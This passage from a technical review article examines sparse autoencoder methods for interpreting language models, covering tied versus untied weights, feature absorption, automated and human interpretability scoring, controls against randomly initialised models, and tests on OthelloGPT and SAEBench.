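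Another commenter, k uhlig, quoted Anthropic's crosstalk argument and Nanda's cosine. The author replied that absorption would produce the same evidence, and asked for a known case in which untied weights find the right features and tied weights do not. Nobody in the thread gave a specific case, though d₁ and d₂ above are a candidate. A tied autoencoder can reconstruct both perfectly by learning the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), but then it represents d₂ as a mixture of two features. A commenter who teaches with such models cautioned that they are often too symmetrical and simple for untied weights to be useful, so tying appears to fix many problems. Another suggestion in the thread was to leave the weights untied and look for signs of absorption in the differences between encoder and decoder, since absorption is dangerous mainly when researchers don't notice it.

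That search would miss a related fault. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few hidden units to represent all the features mixes part of one feature into another, equally in the encoder and the decoder. Tied weights don't prevent this, and Cunningham's dictionaries were small, with an expansion factor of 2.

### Tests on real models

By January 2025, Anthropic had settled on a compromise, in a recipe that Cunningham co-wrote. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, divided by the expansion factor, and the two matrices then train separately. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also starts with tied weights, so that each feature initially detects and adds the same direction. A transcoder's input and output come from different places in the model, so fully tied weights make no sense for it, and Anthropic's recipe starts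 the matrices independently in such cases.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) has the most direct test of tied weights on language models. Brzozowski and Chung trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Tied weights reduced the number of dead features but made reconstruction worse. Cunningham's team had not seen worse reconstruction on the residual stream, perhaps because its dictionaries were smaller. Brzozowski and Chung's expansion factors were about 21 for Pythia and 7 for Gemma, and features overlap more when more of them share the same space.

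Brzozowski and Chung's alternative, aligned training, fixes only the dot product w·d at 1 for every feature and leaves the encoder row otherwise free. It improved reconstruction and reduced dead features to near zero. It also provides the consistent ablation that Huben wanted, without tying the weights. In ordinary autoencoders, features with a higher dot product tended to have higher automated interpretability scores, though the correlation was only 0.32. But aligned training doesn't rule out absorption, because the absorbing solution in the toy model already satisfies w·d = 1. They did not report an absorption score.

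Other recent comparisons change more than the number of weight matrices. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, compared untied autoencoders with tied ones in which most decoder weights were fixed at zero. On Pythia-70M, a tied version with 200 nonzero weights per feature had a relative reconstruction error of 0.415, against 0.343 for the untied one. Two language models rated the autoencoders' features about equally coherent, at 3.72 and 3.59 out of 5, but on only 25 features each.

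Mendoza-Smith also replaced both encoders with a slower algorithm that chooses features one at a time. The errors fell to 0.344 and 0.270, but the gap between the two dictionaries hardly changed. This suggests that the tied autoencoder did worse more because of its dictionary, which the fixed zeros restricted, than because of its encoder. Tying may still have affected which dictionary it learned.

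In vision, *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) reports similar reconstruction for tied and untied autoencoders with 64 features. The tied ones averaged 0.05 dead features and the untied ones 11.43, but the tied version also had no biases, so tying alone may not explain the difference. The developers kept the tied version partly because removing a feature could never increase the distance they were trying to reduce, which is close to Huben's reason.

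*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also supports tying, with a proof that the best tied autoencoder is as good as the best untied one if the true features are perpendicular and each learned feature must represent only one of them. But perpendicular features have no crosstalk, so the proof does not cover the case Anthropic's argument is about.

A decisive experiment would train tied, untied and aligned autoencoders on the same language model, with the same biases and data, and compare them at several dictionary sizes and equal sparsity. It would need to measure absorption as well as reconstruction error. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, already includes an absorption score. It trains a probe, a simple classifier, to find the model's direction for a known feature such as a token's first letter, then measures how much of that feature's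 representation comes from absorbing features rather than the main ones.

The experiment should also separate pairs of features in which one implies the other, such as "short" and "starts with S", from similar features that never occur together. If Anthropic's explanation is right, untied weights will remove false activations in the second group. If they also create no gaps in the first, the case for untied weights is strong. Another test would be to train a tied autoencoder, freeze its decoder and then train the encoder alone. If the reconstruction recovers, the tied dictionary was good enough and only the encoder was too constrained.

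## How each team judged its features

Nobody knows which features a language model has, so neither team could check its results against a correct answer. Anthropic's team looked for a single metric to judge whether an autoencoder had worked, but found none satisfactory. They trusted human judgement more than any metric. Both teams combined several tests. Huben's post lists most of them but leaves out how well each autoencoder preserved the language model's predictions. It also omits Anthropic's comparison of two separately trained models and its control with shuffled weights.

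### Automated interpretability scores

The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written explanation alone. OpenAI researchers devised the method for neurons. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to each feature as follows:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public corpus, and record the feature's activity on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
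2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activity and ask it to explain when the feature fires.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten other fragments, five with high activity and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activity on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activity over these 640 tokens.

Huben's post mentions only GPT-3.5. The team used it for the predictions because scoring requires the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which OpenAI's public interface provided for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

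Scores were often low even when the explanation sounded plausible. Among the first five features in layer 1, the explanation "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one about the letter W scored 0.55.

Cunningham et al. compared their features with four other sets of directions in the residual stream, using 150 features from each set. The first set was the stream's individual coordinates, its nearest equivalent to neurons, and the second was random directions. The third came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The fourth came from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible.

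The autoencoder's features scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers, but ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the advantage almost disappeared in the final layer. Cunningham's team suggested that later features may be more complex, and that many are easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see. Scores fell when the team used only random fragments, but the autoencoder's features still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers.

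Dictionaries with fewer features than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so a high score is not evidence of superposition, which requires more features than dimensions.

Anthropic used Claude 2 for both steps and chose the examples differently. Half of its 60 test examples came from across the feature's whole range of activity, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when researchers see only their strongest activations. Claude predicted the activity of features much better than that of neurons. But when the team weighted the examples by how often they occur in real text, many features scored close to zero, because they fire so rarely that even a few false predictions of activity greatly lower the correlation.

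### Human scoring and promoted tokens

Anthropic also had Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, score 412 intervals of activity across 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He interpreted each one and rated his confidence in the interpretation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the feature made more likely. The maximum score was 14.

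The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, meaning the scorer could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. Weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones. The sample is small and the scorer was an insider, but the scoring was blind and the gap is large, so this is some of the best evidence in either paper that features are easier to interpret than neurons.

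In a second automated test, Claude received a feature's explanation and a list of tokens, half promoted by the feature and half random, and had to judge which could plausibly come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The autoencoder trains only on activations, not on their effect on the output, so its training could not have optimized for this test directly.

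### Individual features and their effects

Both papers examine a few features closely. One feature in Cunningham et al. fires mainly on apostrophes and sometimes weakly on other punctuation. Ablating it lowers the model's score for "s" more than for any other token, which fits a feature that helps complete words such as "let's". Other features respond to apostrophes it does not cover, such as those in "don't" and "I'll".

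Anthropic admits that it cherry-picked features because a simple program could check them. One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activity is above 5. The feature also misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", on which a different feature fires. Ablating the Arabic feature makes Arabic tokens less likely, and fixing it at its maximum makes the model write in Arabic.

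Cunningham's team also tested whether a few features control a particular behaviour, called indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The team replaced Bob with Vanessa, ran the model and stored the new feature values f′. It then ran the original sentence and changed selected features to their stored values:

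x′ = x + (f′₁ − f₁)d₁ + (f′₂ − f₂)d₂ + …

They measured how many features they had to change before the model's predictions resembled those for the Vanessa sentence. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, sparse autoencoder features needed fewer changes and smaller edits than PCA directions. An autoencoder without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. However, the sparsest dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target, because they lost more information.

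PCA is a fairly weak baseline. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a stronger one on the same task in GPT-2 Small. They built features from labelled examples, for instance by averaging the activations for all sentences whose answer is "John" and subtracting the overall average. Some newer autoencoders let them edit the names about as well as these supervised features did, but those autoencoders were trained on sentences from the task itself, while Cunningham et al.'s were trained on general text.

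### How much of the model the features preserve

Interpretable features are of limited use if they leave out most of what the model does, so both teams measured how much worse the model predicted text when they replaced its activation vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions.

In layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the replacement raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or 0.47. Anthropic instead reported the share of loss recovered. If H is the model's normal loss, H₀ its loss when zeros replace the activations, and H* its loss with the reconstructions, then

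loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Anthropic's main dictionary recovered 79% of the extra loss the model would suffer without its MLP layer, and a dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

Cunningham's figure can't be converted to this scale because the paper does not give H₀. Zeros would also do very different damage in the two places. Without its MLP layer, Anthropic's model still has its attention layer and the direct path from input to output, but zeros in the residual stream erase everything the model has computed so far. As an illustration, if that left Pythia-70M guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, H₀ would be 10.8 and the loss recovered would be 94%, despite the 60% rise in perplexity. The measure can therefore overstate how good a reconstruction of the residual stream is.

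Bricken and colleagues were cautious about their own figure too, because they considered a missing MLP layer an especially poor baseline. They also mentioned unpublished experiments in which a transformer trained with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages.

### Features of the model or of the text

Anthropic trained its one-layer model twice from different random starting weights, and trained an autoencoder on each. It then matched every feature from the first model with the feature from the second whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The comparison somewhat favours features, since each had thousands of possible matches and each neuron had only 512. Both models also learned from the same corpus, so their features might agree because they reflect the text rather than the models.

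To test this, the team shuffled the numbers within each of the trained model's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Its features had a higher median automated score than the real model's.

The shuffled model's features scored well because many of them fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them easy to describe and their activity easy to predict. Among the other features, the real model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's did about as well as polysemantic neurons. Human scorers favoured the real model overall. Claude's judgements about which tokens the shuffled model's features promoted were no better than chance, which was inevitable because that model's output weights were random.

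A high automated score shows that an explanation fits a feature's activity, but it doesn't show that the language model learned the feature. This matters more for Cunningham et al., which relied heavily on the score and had no untrained model as a control. Its baselines fairly compare different ways of decomposing the same model. But single-token features may have contributed to the autoencoders' large advantage in early layers, where the residual stream is still close to the token embeddings. The paper doesn't score these features separately, so this is untested.

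In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized the weights in several ways and had a language model judge whether marked tokens matched each feature's explanation. In many settings, trained and random models scored about the same. The gap was larger in small models such as Pythia-70M, which gives some reassurance about Cunningham's results.

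Anthropic's automated scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models in the test on promoted tokens, but Anthropic's appendix reports the opposite for the scores based on activations. Heap and colleagues write that Anthropic's scores had distinguished the models, but the activation-based scores are the ones comparable to their own.

One possible reason is that text is already sparse, because most words and topics are absent from any given passage. If an input is x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same sparse z, which an autoencoder can still find. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random networks make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

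They did distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random models. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed all decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. In a softer version, they let each direction move but required it to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, the softer version had an average automated score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and did at least as well at editing facts such as which country Paris is in.

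But the softer version leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 to almost any direction that training moves it towards, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Completely fixed directions did clearly worse in some tests, explaining 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for normal training, and scoring about 0.6 on editing facts, compared with just over 0.7. They matched normal training when a single feature had to identify a concept such as a text's topic or sentiment. With tens of thousands of features, some will fit by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

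### Searching for features known in advance

Huben mainly doubted whether the method finds the features researchers care about. In early 2024, again writing as Robert Aizi, he tested it on OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had shown that such a model represents whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's, which gave him 192 features to look for.

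Huben trained his own version of the model, then trained probes on labelled boards. The probes reliably detected 180 of the 192, failing only on the four central squares. He then trained an autoencoder of the type Cunningham's team had used, with tied weights and 1,024 features. Only nine of its features met the same standard, and all nine detected only whether a square was empty. Using earlier layers and untied weights raised the number to 33.

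Huben's model made illegal predictions about 5% of the time, far more often than the original OthelloGPT, but another group got very similar results with the original. Defenders objected that researchers don't get to choose a model's concepts. If rows of same-coloured pieces are common, for example, one feature for a whole row is sparser than a feature for each square. One of Huben's features did respond when five adjacent squares were all white. He replied that this was part of his concern, since an autoencoder might find many interpretable features and still miss the ones people understand and need.

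Other work on board games has been more favourable to autoencoders. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports features that detect properties of the board in chess and Othello models. Heap and colleagues note that the paper also found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones, so tests with known answers can distinguish the two even when automated scores can't. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) found autoencoders more informative than probes about how OthelloGPT combines features, because probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification.

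Huben later compared two of Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. He took 22 safety-related features from the dictionary of 1 million features and looked for related ones in the dictionary of 34 million. He found counterparts for seven, including biological weapons and plots to seize power, but none for the other 15, which included phishing and spying. He concluded that the method does not find a consistent set of features. The evidence is suggestive at best, because he matched short descriptions by eye and did not compare the features' activity or directions.

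He also objected to naming features after their strongest activations. By his reading of Anthropic's graph, at least 90% of the activations of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature had nothing to do with the bridge. An alarm based on a feature for errors in code would therefore go off constantly or, with a higher threshold, miss real errors. Anthropic's Arabic feature had a milder version of the same weakness.

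### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Huben proposed searching a corpus for the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" to see how often the feature failed to fire on it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a general test of this kind. They had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activate a feature, without explaining the feature to it, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

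In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had automated scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. However, the test excluded almost 80% of the sample because those features were rare or needed a long context. The failures were real, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its actual examples, close to the 83% for the actual examples themselves. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, although larger dictionaries tend to do better on reconstruction and automated scores.

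*SAEBench* combines eight measures, including loss recovered, automated scores and the removal of unwanted knowledge. Its developers trained over 200 autoencoders of seven types and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably make them more useful. As an extreme example, they describe an infinitely wide dictionary that could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active feature per input and reveal nothing about the model.

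The Matryoshka autoencoder was the clearest case in their results. Its full dictionary contains smaller nested dictionaries that must also reconstruct the input. It was slightly worse on the traditional measures but best on five of the eight measures overall, including absorption and the separation of concepts. This supports the view that the 2023 designs can be improved, and that loss and sparsity alone are poor guides to improving them. On several of the tasks, however, simpler methods outperformed every autoencoder.

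Korznikov and colleagues cite further negative results, including a 2025 case study by Kantamneni and others of sparse probing, which uses a few features to classify text. They take the study as evidence that autoencoders generalize poorly across tasks. They also cite Leask and others, who argue that autoencoders do not find canonical units, a single basic set of features into which a model's activity divides. Anthropic's team had left that question open in 2023, taking no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. It did think the matches between its two models suggested that features have some existence beyond a single model.
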